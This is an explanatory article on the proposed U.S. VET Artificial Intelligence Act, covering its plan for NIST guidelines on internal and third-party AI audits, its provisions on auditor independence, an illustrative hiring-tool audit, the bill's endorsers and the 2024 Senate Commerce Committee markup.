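# The VET AI Act and its plan for third-party AI audits

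## Why two senators wanted outside checks on AI companies

The Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy (VET) Artificial Intelligence Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and guidance, to draw up voluntary guidelines for checking artificial intelligence systems. The guidelines would cover both checks a company does itself and checks by outsiders. Senators John Hickenlooper, a Democrat from Colorado, and Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican from West Virginia, introduced the bill in July 2024 as S. 4769 (U.S. Senate, *VET Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2024) and again in July 2025 as S. 2615 (U.S. Senate, *VET Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Neither version has become law.

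The bill's term for this kind of check is "assurance", meaning an evaluation that verifies claims about an AI system or finds faults in the system or its management. Hickenlooper used the everyday word, "audit", when he first proposed the idea.

### Company claims and who checks them

Companies that build AI systems publish accounts of how they trained a model, how they tested it and how they manage its risks. Some of the testing is red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. When the two senators introduced the bill, Senator Hickenlooper's office said companies make these claims "without any external verification." Customers and regulators therefore have no independent findings to compare with a company's account. In the same announcement, Jason Green-Lowe, who headed an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, said outsiders cannot tell whether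 a company's evaluation was complete, accurate or honest.

On January 31, 2024, OpenAI released a paper assessing whether its own models raise the risk of biological weapons. The company's answer was roughly "not much." Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, called the paper misleading and pointed out that company white papers are not peer-reviewed, as Axios reported in *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how* (2024).

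The phrase "without any external verification" slightly overstated the problem even then. Axios also described a growing number of firms that sold evaluations of AI models, and OpenAI had invited outside experts to apply to its red-teaming network. But when developers used outside evaluators, they chose the evaluators themselves, and there was no common standard for what to examine. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists made the complaint more precisely in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, saying that safety claims still depend on evaluations that companies produce or vendors that companies select.

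### The "Trust, but Verify" speech

Hickenlooper presented his proposal on February 5, 2024, in a keynote in Boulder at the annual conference of Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy center at the University of Colorado Law School. He called his framework "Trust, but Verify," a phrase he admitted was a cliché. At the time, he chaired the Senate Commerce Committee's Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Product Safety, and Data Security, where he had held a hearing in September 2023 on making AI more transparent to consumers.

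Hickenlooper pointed to the history of social media. He said Congress had largely let the platforms regulate themselves, and bills had stalled while people came to harm, including children exploited on the platforms and young people who took their own lives. He asked whether the country wanted to repeat that with AI. In the text his office released, *Hickenlooper Proposes AI Auditing Standards, Calls for Protecting Consumer Data, Increasing Transparency* (2024), he named three priorities for regulation: transparency together with public literacy about AI, data privacy, and international coalitions.

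Hickenlooper called for audits near the end, separately from those priorities. He acknowledged that many companies already ran risk assessments voluntarily, but he did not think the public could rely on self-reporting in the long term. He wanted "qualified third parties" to audit generative AI systems, which produce text, images or sound, and to verify that companies were complying with federal law. He proposed starting with criteria for auditors and a way to certify them. He warned that without a common baseline, companies would look for the cheapest auditor willing to do a superficial check.

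He went further in the discussion afterward, according to the transcript of Silicon Flatirons' *2024 Flagship Conference* (2024). He distinguished an "assessment" before a product reaches consumers from an "audit" once it is in use, though he allowed that the words are interchangeable, and he said there had to be "an audit with consequences." But the bill that followed would neither require companies to undergo audits nor penalize them for failing one. Two of his other answers that day already suggested a milder approach. He said that any legislation would have to be bipartisan, and he preferred the simplest possible rules for the clearest risks because, he complained, established companies shape regulation to protect themselves.

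Hickenlooper argued against self-regulation again at a Punchbowl News event in June 2024, comparing it to letting high school students grade their own papers, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Hickenlooper on AI Auditing Standards* (2024). Asked what kind of third party could oversee AI, he replied, "It's got to be somebody." The answer was vague, but it was hard to be much more specific in 2024.

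### The comparison with financial audits

The sponsors' offices say the proposed evaluators would do a job like that of financial auditors. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, made the same comparison in a March 2024 report on AI accountability. One part of that report, *Financial Assurance* (2024), describes the institutions behind an audit of an American public company.

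The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private nonprofit, writes the accounting principles, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, recognizes them as "generally accepted." A company's managers prepare the accounts and certify claims about the figures and about their internal controls. An independent certified professional then reviews those claims against the standards. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, to oversee these auditors. The board sets auditing standards, registers and inspects audit firms, and can discipline them. The SEC approves the board's rules and its budget.

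In 2024 some firms were ready to examine AI companies' claims, but there were no settled standards to examine them against and no board to oversee the examiners. NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024) described a "dearth of consensus technical standards" for evaluating AI systems and called it a barrier to assurance. PwC, the accounting firm, had told the agency that the word "audit" means little without an accepted body of standards, because a reader cannot know how much work the auditor did or what qualified the auditor to do it. BSA, a software industry group, warned that audits would vary in quality because auditors would measure against different benchmarks. Nicola Morini Bianzino, the chief technology officer of EY, another big accounting firm, told Axios that he did not know technically how an AI audit could work as a certifying mark. He expected something closer to the risk management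 banks practice. The accounting firms' doubts deserve some weight because these firms hoped to sell the services.

The bill's premise is that AI auditing lacks standards and that they should therefore be written, but some critics think the problem is more fundamental. *The Hickenlooper AI Auditing Bill*, an analysis from the free-market think tank R Street, argues that auditing an algorithm is nothing like auditing a ledger, because no measurement can establish the scientifically correct amount of privacy or safety in a system. Nonnecke (2024), in *Mandated Third-Party AI Audits are Coming*, gives bias as an example. NIST has identified more than 50 types of bias, and correcting one may bring out another, so an auditor who reports on "AI bias" has to state which types the audit covered.

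These objections limit what an audit can certify, but an outsider can still check whether a company ran the test it described and got the result it reported, which is fairly close to checking an entry in the books. To judge whether the system is safe enough, someone first has to decide how much risk is acceptable. NTIA similarly observed that a technical standard may explain how to measure a risk without setting the level at which it becomes intolerable. Meeting such a standard does not show that a company manages the risk acceptably. NTIA believed that setting and enforcing that level would take separate legal requirements.

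The comparison is also weak because public companies are required to undergo audits, under rules that grew out of the 1929 crash and the scandals of the early 2000s. Even under these rules, Nonnecke points out, conflicts of interest and thin oversight led to disasters in the financial sector. In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology raised a related worry in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

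### Why the job would go to NIST

NIST measures things and publishes guidance on how to measure them. For example, it has tested the accuracy of commercial facial recognition software since 2002 and found that accuracy differed by race and gender. In January 2023 it released the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance on finding and managing the risks of AI systems. The framework is general so that it can fit many uses, but Nonnecke observes that this flexibility leaves companies unclear about best practice. NIST also does not certify or validate AI products, as Axios noted, so a company can say it follows the framework without NIST confirming it. One stated purpose of Hickenlooper and Capito's bill is to further the framework's goals.

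The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in early 2024 to work on ways to test advanced AI models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he told the center to focus on demonstrable national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI remains part of NIST and tests companies' models under voluntary agreements. When the senators reintroduced their bill eight weeks after the announcement, its text still used the old name, "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute."

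Neither body has the power to regulate AI companies, which was an advantage for this bill. R Street argues that NIST's standards won wide acceptance because the agency develops them collaboratively and they are voluntary. It also thought that bills building on an existing agency had a better chance of agreement than proposals for a new regulator or a licensing scheme. When Hickenlooper announced the bill on July 1, 2024, Axios similarly expected its light touch to appeal to Republicans. Divyansh Kaushik, a senior fellow at American Policy Ventures, said in Washington Technology's *Lawmaker set to introduce bill to standardize AI system testing* that best practices usually come first, standards grow out of them, and regulation follows. On this view, a mandate written before voluntary guidelines exist would have little to refer to.

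*Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (2024), which Goodman drafted with the staff of NTIA, NIST's sister agency, recommended that federal agencies help create guidelines for AI audits and auditors, and that they require independent evaluations of high-risk systems where needed. Alan Davidson, who ran NTIA, told reporters that the government should require independent audits of the highest-risk systems, such as those that directly affect physical safety or health, Roll Call reported in *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). The VET bill adopts the recommendation for guidelines but doesn't require audits.

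The choice of NIST raised several concerns. R Street feared that officials would regulate developers indirectly, through guidance that is voluntary only in name. NTIA reported the opposite concern, familiar from cybersecurity, that voluntary standards give companies too little reason to comply. Axios wrote that the bill would further strain an agency already short of resources.

### Capito's reason for joining

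Hickenlooper announced the bill alone while his office looked for co-sponsors. Capito, who also sat on the Commerce Committee, had joined by its introduction on July 24. She said she supported it because the guidelines would be voluntary. In her office's announcement, she called the bill "commonsense" and said the guidelines would "only help the development of systems that choose to adopt them." She repeated the point almost word for word when her office announced the 2025 version.

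The two sponsors supported the same bill for different reasons. Hickenlooper said guardrails had to be in place before AI did more harm than good. By 2025, when Republicans held the Senate and he had become the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, MeriTalk quoted him as saying that "the horse is already out of the barn." In her statements, Capito described the guidelines as a service to companies that want them and named no harm that an audit would prevent.

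She did support some binding rules. In the same announcement, she asked the committee to pass the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024), which she and Hickenlooper had both co-sponsored. According to R Street, that bill would have required deployers of the most critical AI systems, meaning the organizations that operate them, to follow certification plans from NIST or risk fines.

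### How a Senate bill moves, and how it lapses

A senator introduces a bill, the Senate gives it a number, and the presiding officer refers it to the committee that covers its subject. Most bills stop there. If the committee's chair takes one up, the members hold a markup, a meeting where they amend the text and vote on sending it to the full Senate. The committee then reports the bill, and it goes on the Senate's calendar, a list of measures ready for the floor, which does not guarantee a debate or a vote. To become law, the bill must pass both the Senate and the House of Representatives with identical wording, and then the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto.

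All of this has to happen within one Congress, which lasts two years. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, and a sponsor who wants to try again has to introduce a new bill with a new number. S. 4769 got through committee and reached the Senate calendar on December 18, 2024, about two weeks before the 118th Congress ended. The *Votes* page on LegiScan, a legislation tracker, now lists it as dead. Hickenlooper and Capito included the committee's changes in S. 2615, but the new bill had to go through the process from the beginning. LegiScan's *US SB2615* shows it pending before the Commerce Committee, with no action since the day it was introduced. S. 2615 will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law first.

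## What NIST, the Commerce Department and auditors would have to do

The bill would require the director of NIST to write guidelines for auditing AI systems. The Secretary of Commerce would then appoint a committee on auditors' qualifications and study the organizations that carry out audits. The bill would place no duties on companies or auditors.

The text of S. 2615 has not changed since it was introduced. GovInfo, the government's document service, listed no other version in its February 2026 record, and LegiScan also lists the introduced text as the latest.

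### Internal and external assurance

The bill covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That definition is broad enough to include chatbots, credit-scoring models and programs that sort job applications, so one set of guidelines would have to work for all of them.

The Senate text of S. 2615 defines two kinds of assurance. In an internal assurance, a company's own staff evaluate its system, with a reporting line that encourages impartiality and prevents conflicts of interest. In an external assurance, a nonaffiliated third party evaluates the system, following either NIST's guidelines or other voluntary consensus standards.

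Both kinds of assurance can serve either of two purposes. One is to verify claims about how the system works and how the company tested it, including whether the system is fit for its intended purpose. The other is to find significant errors or inconsistencies in the company's testing, risk management or governance, or substantial vulnerabilities in the system. The bill joins the two purposes with "or", so an evaluator who only checks the company's claims has still done an assurance.

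The definition of external assurance includes looking for "any negative societal impact," but the Commerce Committee cut that phrase from the definition of internal assurance in 2024. A company's own reviewers could therefore meet the definition without considering effects on society. They would still have guidance on harm to individuals, which NIST would have to address for both kinds of assurance.

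### What NIST would write

NIST would have one year from enactment to produce the guidelines, working with public and private organizations, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. It would have to post every complete draft on its website and take public comments on at least one for 30 days or more. After publication, NIST would review the guidelines at least every two years.

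The first task is to identify voluntary consensus standards that address five subjects:

- safeguards for consumer privacy
- methods to assess and reduce harm that AI systems do to individuals
- the quality of datasets
- documentation, disclosure and provenance information (where data or content came from) for people outside the company
- governance and process controls

NIST would then add best practices and procedures for these subjects, along with common definitions of testing methods. It would have to align its guidelines with existing standards, including international ones, and incorporate those standards as far as possible, so much of the job would be selecting and combining other people's work.

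That may be difficult, because much of the existing material is too general or covers only part of an audit. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) found few usable evaluation resources that cover an AI system from design through deployment. Few address both how an organization builds a system and what results the system produces, and few have been shown to work in practice. An auditor following the VET bill would need help assessing both the development process and the results, since the bill's definitions cover a company's governance as well as its product.

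NIST has already outlined a related standard on AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The outline proposed a general framework to help practitioners design their own tests. Because testing methods are changing so quickly, NIST did not expect to recommend specific methods or technical details. It also planned to hand the draft to standards bodies, where it would have no more influence than an ordinary contributor. If the VET guidelines were equally general, they would share the vagueness Nonnecke saw in the AI Risk Management Framework.

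The bill would require NIST's guidelines to cover several practical details. They would have to recommend criteria for deciding how often and under what circumstances to do an assurance, and how much it should cover, given the system's risks and uses. They would also specify the minimum information and technical resources that an evaluator should receive. This is probably the most useful requirement, because an auditor who sees too little cannot check much. NIST would also give guidance on how a company may disclose results, make corrections and document them, and recommend ways to protect personal data and trade secrets during the assurance.

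The bill would also bar NIST's guidelines from prescribing "any specific solution" or requiring a particular technology product or service. NIST could describe a kind of test for bias, for example, but could not require a particular vendor's software to run it. The bill does not define "solution," so a cautious agency might hesitate even to single out one benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks).

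### The committee on qualifications and the study of auditors

Within 90 days of the guidelines' publication, the Secretary of Commerce would set up the Artificial Intelligence Assurance Qualifications Advisory Committee. It would have at most 20 members, with at least one representative from each of 12 groups: AI developers; AI deployers; AI assessors; universities; consumer advocates; and civil rights, labor, public health, public safety, accreditation, workforce development and nonprofit assurance organizations.

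The committee would examine how other fields license, certify or accredit independent organizations that check compliance with rules, and decide which lessons apply to AI. Within a year it would publish recommendations on the qualifications, licensing, independence and accountability that evaluators should have. It would also advise on whether existing programs, alone or combined, could accredit evaluators, meaning formally recognize them as competent to do a particular kind of evaluation. The Secretary would have to consider the advice but not follow it.

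The Secretary would start the study within the same 90 days. It would assess whether the organizations that do assurances, including companies' internal teams, have the staff, tools, methods and computing power to follow the guidelines. It would also cover demand for audits, the supply of auditors and how well they protect confidential information, and whether laboratories already accredited under NIST's National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program could take on external assurances of AI. The Secretary would report to the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Science Committee and any relevant federal agencies within a year of starting the study. The bill requires the advisory committee's report to be made public but does not require the same of the study.

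The deadlines are easier to follow with dates. Suppose the next Congress passed the same text and it became law on March 1, 2027. If everyone used all the time allowed, the schedule would look like this:

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the guidelines | NIST | 1 year from enactment | March 1, 2028 |
| Set up the advisory committee | Commerce Secretary | 90 days from publication | May 30, 2028 |
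| Begin the study | Commerce Secretary | 90 days from publication | May 30, 2028 |
| Report on qualifications | Advisory committee | 1 year from its creation | May 30, 2029 |
| Report on the study | Commerce Secretary | 1 year from its start | May 30, 2029 |
| Review the guidelines | NIST | 2 years from publication | March 1, 2030 |
| Disband the committee | Advisory committee | 1 year from its report | May 30, 2030 |

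The later deadlines depend on when NIST publishes the guidelines. If NIST published them six months late, the committee and the study could start six months late too.

The order is a little awkward. The auditing guidelines would be available almost 15 months before the committee had to advise on who should do the audits. The committee and the study would also run at the same time, so the committee might finish its recommendations on qualifications without knowing what the study had found about the people available. NIST could take both reports into account when it reviewed the guidelines, or sooner, but the bill does not require it to.

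### An audit of a hiring tool

An invented case shows how the provisions would work together. In the fall of 2028, a software company (the "developer" in the bill's terms) wants an audit of its program for ranking job applicants. A hospital chain (the "deployer") uses the program to decide whom to interview. The developer wants the audit because customers have started asking for one, and it chooses an evaluator that has tested its products before. In 2027, the evaluator got $2 million of its $5 million in revenue, or 40%, from this developer.

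The evaluator must pass four tests to count as a nonaffiliated third party. First, it must not be tied to the developer or deployer by common ownership or common corporate control. The evaluator has a different parent company, so it seems to pass this test. The answer would be less clear if one investment fund held small stakes in both the evaluator and the developer, because the bill sets no minimum size for a shared stake.

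The evaluator must also be able to "demonstrate financial independence" from the developer or deployer. The bill doesn't define the phrase, set a percentage or name anyone to judge whether an evaluator has met the requirement. Suppose an evaluator earns two-fifths of its revenue from one developer. It could reasonably claim to be independent because it has its own accounts, owes the developer nothing and earns most of its money elsewhere. A skeptic could also reasonably argue that it isn't independent, because it might lose that revenue if it wrote a harsh report.

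The test can hardly exclude every evaluator paid by the company it examines, because that would disqualify much of the field. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which proposes grades of auditor independence, classifies most third-party audits of algorithms as the work of separate organizations that the audited party pays. If the test allows some payment, someone has to decide how much is acceptable.

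The international ethics code for accountants allows the usual practice of clients negotiating and paying audit fees, but says it might threaten independence, according to a text from IFAC, the international accountancy federation. For public interest clients, such as listed companies, ICAEW's *Fees charged to audit clients* describes a 15% threshold for dependence on one client's fees.

Even under that rule, a firm has to give up the client only if the dependence continues after its fifth-year audit opinion, with a narrow public-interest exception, according to IRBA's *Summary of Prohibitions in the IESBA Code Applicable to Audits of PIEs* (2024), a guide from South Africa's audit regulator. An evaluator at 40% would be far over the accountants' limit but would not necessarily have to resign at once. The evaluator also does other work for this developer. IESBA's *Final Pronouncement*, from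 the board that writes the code, prohibits firms from letting such services influence the audit fee.

The VET bill's advisory committee could recommend a similar threshold, since independence is one of its subjects, but in this example its report would not be due until the following May. Until then, the evaluator could decide for itself that 40% was acceptable.

Under the next test, the evaluator must not employ anyone who is also employed by the developer or deployer. This rules out an engineer with jobs at both companies, but an engineer who left the developer last month could lead the audit. Read literally, the test can also be too strict, because a receptionist at the evaluator who worked weekends at one of the chain's hospitals would disqualify the whole firm.

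The evaluator must also have demonstrated expertise in relevant technical fields, including data privacy and security and AI risk management, and be familiar with the type of system under evaluation. The bill doesn't mention statistics or employment discrimination, although an audit of a hiring tool would need expertise in both. It also doesn't say who decides whether an evaluator qualifies, because the Commerce Committee removed language tying this requirement to NIST's guidelines in 2024.

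Suppose the evaluator considers all four tests met. The developer then settles the audit's scope, perhaps using NIST's criteria. It has told customers that its program treats men and women equally, and it asks the evaluator to verify that claim. Following Nonnecke's advice, the evaluator should state that the audit does not cover age or disability. The audit might also miss the hospital chain's own settings if the evaluator tested only the program's standard version.

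The evaluator then asks for access. Black-box access would let it submit résumés and see the rankings, while white-box access would let it examine the program's inner workings. According to *Who Audits Whom*, black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, and so is white-box access if nobody has vouched for the authenticity of the records. NIST's guidelines might recommend access to at least the code and the original test data. The developer could still refuse, leaving the evaluator to choose between a weaker audit and no contract. Since real résumés contain personal data, the two companies would also need a confidentiality agreement, which NIST's advice could help them draft.

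The four tests don't cover dependence on a shared AI model. An evaluator might grade the hiring tool's rankings with the same model the tool runs on. *Who Audits Whom* points out that the evaluator would then probably share the tool's blind spots. The paper notes that when several decision-makers use the same model, people rejected by one tend to be rejected by all. An evaluator could therefore repeat the developer's mistakes even if it were financially independent.

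For the audit itself, the evaluator writes 500 pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's first name, and the program ranks men and women the same. The developer's own test had produced the same result. The evaluator then writes another 500 pairs in which one applicant has taken a year off work. In 300 of these pairs, the program ranks the applicant with the career break lower. Because women take time off to care for children more often than men do, the program may put them at a disadvantage without using their names.

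The evaluator can confirm that the developer ran the test it described and got the result it reported. It can also report that the test was too narrow to support the claim of equal treatment. That flaw would probably count as a significant error in testing, though the bill does not define "significant." It is harder to judge whether ranking candidates lower for a career break is unfair or a legitimate hiring preference. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

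The developer would decide whether to correct the problem. It could retrain the program and have it tested again, or leave the program as it is. NIST's guidance would cover how to make and document a correction, and might recommend another audit after a major change.

Disclosure would also be optional. The guidance would describe how a developer "may disclose, as appropriate," the results. The developer could publish the whole report, share it with the hospital chain in confidence or keep it secret. It could also announce only that an independent evaluator had confirmed its test of male and female names, which would be true but misleading. Existing laws on discrimination and deceptive advertising would still apply, but the bill would not give the hospital chain or the rejected applicants any right to see the findings.

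### Differences between the sponsors' summary and the text

In press releases, Senator Hickenlooper's office in 2024 and Senator Capito's office in 2025 both summarized the guidelines as covering "verification and red-teaming of AI systems," but the word "red-teaming" does not appear in the bill. This gap is fairly minor, because the bill covers testing in general and the search for substantial vulnerabilities. NIST could include red-teaming under either, but would not have to.

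The summaries also described a committee that would recommend criteria for people or organizations seeking certification to conduct assurances. Under the bill's text, the committee would recommend qualifications and consider whether existing programs could provide accreditation, but the bill does not require anyone to create a certificate or a body to issue it. The summaries assigned the study of the auditing sector to NIST, while the text assigns it to the Secretary of Commerce. Nonnecke, writing before the bill was introduced in 2024, described both provisions the same way the sponsors' announcement had.

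The two offices say evaluators would verify that companies comply with "established guardrails," but the bill itself establishes none for companies. An evaluator could compare a system with voluntary standards or with the company's own claims, but the bill has no penalty for a company that did badly, refused an audit or ignored the guidelines. R Street praised this choice as wise because it believes rigid audit requirements would bring costly paperwork and slow innovation.

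The bill also authorizes no funding. Congress usually authorizes spending in one law and provides the money in another. If Congress did neither, NIST would have to write the guidelines using its existing budget, and the Commerce Department would have to pay for the committee and the study the same way. When Dan Correa, the chief executive of the Federation of American Scientists, endorsed the bill in 2024, he said that NIST should have enough resources to lead on AI standards.

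## Supporters, opponents and progress in Congress

Senator Hickenlooper's office announced the VET AI Act on July 1, 2024, saying that NIST would write guidelines and recommendations for "the certification of third-party evaluators." When Hickenlooper and Capito introduced the bill on July 24, the office used nearly the same sentence but left out "the certification of." No version of the bill would create a certificate, but a week after the introduction the Center for AI Policy still described it as "offering voluntary certification for third-party AI evaluators."

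### Who endorsed the bill

Senator Hickenlooper's office published statements from 11 organizations the day after the introduction. They praised the same text for quite different reasons.

Two of the bill's supporters, the Center for AI Policy and Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaign for AI safety and wanted someone to check what AI companies say about their own systems. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy hoped for third-party standards that would show whether a model "can be trusted to behave as intended." Eric Gastfriend, who ran Americans for Responsible Innovation, called independent verification one of the most pressing challenges in AI governance and thought it would matter more as AI became more capable. Both men treated the bill as only a step toward that goal, since companies could decline an audit.

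The industry groups wanted flexibility. Josh Landau of CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, said responsible AI "requires flexible regulation" and welcomed the reliance on voluntary consensus standards. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA) asked for "pragmatic guardrails" and liked the plan for an advisory committee and a study of the auditing sector. John Larson, who led the AI business at the consulting firm Booz Allen, said a one-size-fits-all approach would be impractical and praised the bill for considering how a system is used and how risky it is. Google also backed the bill, according to FedScoop's *Senate Commerce Committee advances several bills on AI*. The article named OpenAI as a supporter of three other AI bills before the committee, but not of this one.

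The bill posed little risk to these companies. They could ignore NIST's guidelines or use them to reassure customers, and a consulting firm might win some of the auditing work.

The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association for people who audit their own organizations, helped draft the bill. Its chief executive, Anthony Pugliese, said the institute had given Hickenlooper's staff "legislative language that was included" in the bill, but he did not say which words. The bill covers a company's internal assurances as well as outside ones, and the institute's members would be natural candidates to do the internal work. The institute therefore had a direct interest in the bill, which makes its praise weaker evidence of the bill's quality than an outsider's would be.

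The remaining five were policy and professional bodies:

- Michele Stockwell of BPC Action, the advocacy arm of the Bipartisan Policy Center, expected more people and businesses to adopt AI if they trusted it.
- Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, thought a standard method of evaluation would help make American systems "among the most trusted in the global market."
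- David Mindham of IEEE-USA, which represents engineers, said the public was increasingly at a loss about whom to trust on AI.
- Dan Correa of the Federation of American Scientists wanted more certainty for developers, deployers and evaluators while the country worked out how to regulate AI.
- Prem Trivedi of the Open Technology Institute (OTI) called the bill a necessary step toward "a meaningful regulatory environment" and said its alignment with international standards would help companies comply abroad.

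Trivedi also said the bill "sets a rigorous bar" for auditing, but the bill leaves NIST to set that bar. Leaving such decisions for later probably explains much of the bill's support. A group that wanted regulation and a trade association that wanted flexibility could both endorse it because it postponed questions they were likely to disagree on, such as how demanding an audit should be and who may perform one.

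### The July 31 markup

The Senate Commerce Committee took up the bill a week after its introduction. The committee had already delayed the markup several times, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024). Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, chaired the committee, and Ted Cruz of Texas, its senior Republican, had filed dozens of amendments to the bills on the agenda.

Cruz's main target was the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bill by Cantwell and the Indiana Republican Todd Young that would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. One of his amendments would have replaced the bill with measures that included a 10-year moratorium on regulations drawn from President Biden's executive order on AI.

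The VET AI Act's two sponsors, Capito and Hickenlooper, did not agree on AI policy in general. The transcript that Forbes posted with its video of the meeting shows them split over three of Cruz's proposals in roll-call votes on the Cantwell-Young bill. Capito voted with Cruz each time, and Hickenlooper voted against him by proxy. The committee rejected all three proposals. The votes were 14 to 12 against banning environmental assessments of AI, 14 to 12 against rescinding Biden's order, and 15 to 11 against making federal agencies get Congress's approval for agreements with foreign governments on AI regulation.

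When the VET AI Act came up, Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, moved to approve it with seven amendments, four from Cruz and three from Hickenlooper. She read out only the amendments' numbers, and nobody described what they did.

In the discussion that followed, Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered an amendment under which NIST would convene a consortium to develop ways to measure AI's energy use and environmental effects. Developers could then voluntarily report their own figures. Markey noted that one of the bill's purposes was to further NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and argued that climate change was one of the risks.

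Hickenlooper said he supported the intent but could not support the amendment. It called for a study led by the Environmental Protection Agency, which was outside the committee's jurisdiction, and he wanted to build a bipartisan consensus first. Markey admitted that he didn't have the votes and withdrew the amendment. During the exchange, which took about 13 minutes, no senator asked who would qualify as an auditor or what an audit should cover.

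The committee then approved the bill by voice vote, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) confirms. Someone answered "no," but a voice vote doesn't record who voted which way. In the Center for AI Policy's *Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense AI Governance and Innovation* (2024), Green-Lowe spoke of "a series of nearly unanimous votes." That description was generous, since only one of the four bills he was praising went to a roll call on approval. That bill, the CREATE AI Act, which would set up shared computing resources for AI researchers, passed 19 to 7.

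### What Cruz objected to

Cruz argued against the AI bills as a group in his opening statement, which his staff released as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He described two approaches, one in which European-style officials micromanage AI companies and another in which entrepreneurs are free to take risks. He credited the second with the growth of the American economy since the early internet.

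He also accused large AI companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. He said they exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud rules that burden their smaller competitors. He argued that China gains while American companies struggle to comply. He predicted that the biggest effect of overly broad regulation would be "the riches bestowed on the consultant and contractor class."

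Cruz accepted legislation if it was "incremental and targeted." His example was the Take It Down Act, his bill with Klobuchar against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes. He said that, unlike many of the other AI bills that day, it dealt narrowly with a harm people were actually suffering.

He did not name the VET bill in that statement or later in the meeting. He let it pass on a voice vote with four of his amendments attached. Later that morning he described the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act as the only AI bill on the agenda that contemplated mandatory standards and certifications, implying that the VET bill did not.

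Just before the meeting ended, Cruz said many of the bills passed by voice vote still needed considerable work, and that he would not support "a number of them" on the Senate floor until that work was done. He did not say whether the VET bill was among them. FGS Global, a consultancy, reported that he would oppose the bills unless the Senate amended them, which is broader than what he said.

The sponsors answered complaints about heavy regulation by saying that the guidelines would be voluntary. Capito made that point when she introduced the bill, and Cantwell repeated it in her opening remarks at the markup.

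It is a weaker answer to another argument Cruz made that day, about the Cantwell-Young bill. He warned that federal agencies would adopt NIST's risk framework as their standard for regulating AI, and that developers would then be "audited on it, required to certify it." R Street had the same worry about guidance that is voluntary only in name. The VET bill would not stop another agency from using its existing powers to make NIST's audit guidelines compulsory. Cruz's remark about consultants also fits an auditing bill fairly well, although he did not apply it to this one.

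### What the committee changed

The committee's version is the U.S. Senate's *Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy (VET) Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which shows the deleted and inserted words side by side. These are the main changes:

| Subject | As introduced in July 2024 | As reported in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' qualifications | NIST and the advisory committee would both recommend them | Only the advisory committee would |
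| Internal assurance | One possible purpose was to find negative societal impact | The committee deleted the phrase |
| Advisory committee | At most 15 members, covering 11 groups | At most 20 members, covering 12 groups |
| Publication | A standalone document, or part of a later risk framework or Safety Institute guidance | A standalone document only |
| Updates | From time to time, as NIST's director saw fit | A review at least every two years |
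| Public drafts | Every draft | Every complete draft |
| Name of the guidance | "Guidelines" | "Technical guidelines" |

The change to qualifications matters most. The original bill gave two bodies the same job, and the deletion removed the risk that they would give conflicting advice. But it also created the gap of almost 15 months between the guidelines and any official advice on who should do the audits. Originally, NIST would have had to publish both together.

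The committee's deletion of "negative societal impact" removed only an optional purpose. The original text listed looking for such effects as one of several purposes joined by "or," so a company's reviewers could already have skipped it.

On the same day, the committee added a Cruz amendment aimed at AI ethics rules to the Cantwell-Young bill. According to Transformer, an AI newsletter, the amendment directed the president to bar agencies from saying that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way." A similar objection to the subject in general does not easily explain the deletion in the VET bill, because the committee left the phrase about societal impact in that bill's definition of external assurance.

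The larger advisory committee would give the Commerce Secretary more freedom in choosing members. If each group took one seat, the original bill left four seats for the Secretary to fill at will, and the amended bill leaves eight. The Secretary could use them to add technical experts or to give AI companies more seats than consumer advocates. The description of the twelfth group, "nonprofit assurance professional organizations," fits the Institute of Internal Auditors, but the institute's public endorsement did not include a request for a seat.

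Under the new publication rule, NIST could no longer put its audit advice inside a revised risk framework, where readers might overlook it. The guidelines would also not depend on the Safety Institute to publish them, which turned out to be useful because the Commerce Department renamed the institute and changed its priorities less than a year after the markup.

The committee also defined "AI system" in the bill itself instead of referring to an earlier law. The definition closely follows the one used by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. This fits the bill's goal of aligning NIST's work with international standards.

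It is unclear which changes Cruz obtained and which came from Hickenlooper, because the printed bill does not attribute them. Committees often explain their amendments in a written report, but this committee sent the bill to the Senate without one, according to the legislation tracker Congress Docket (2024).

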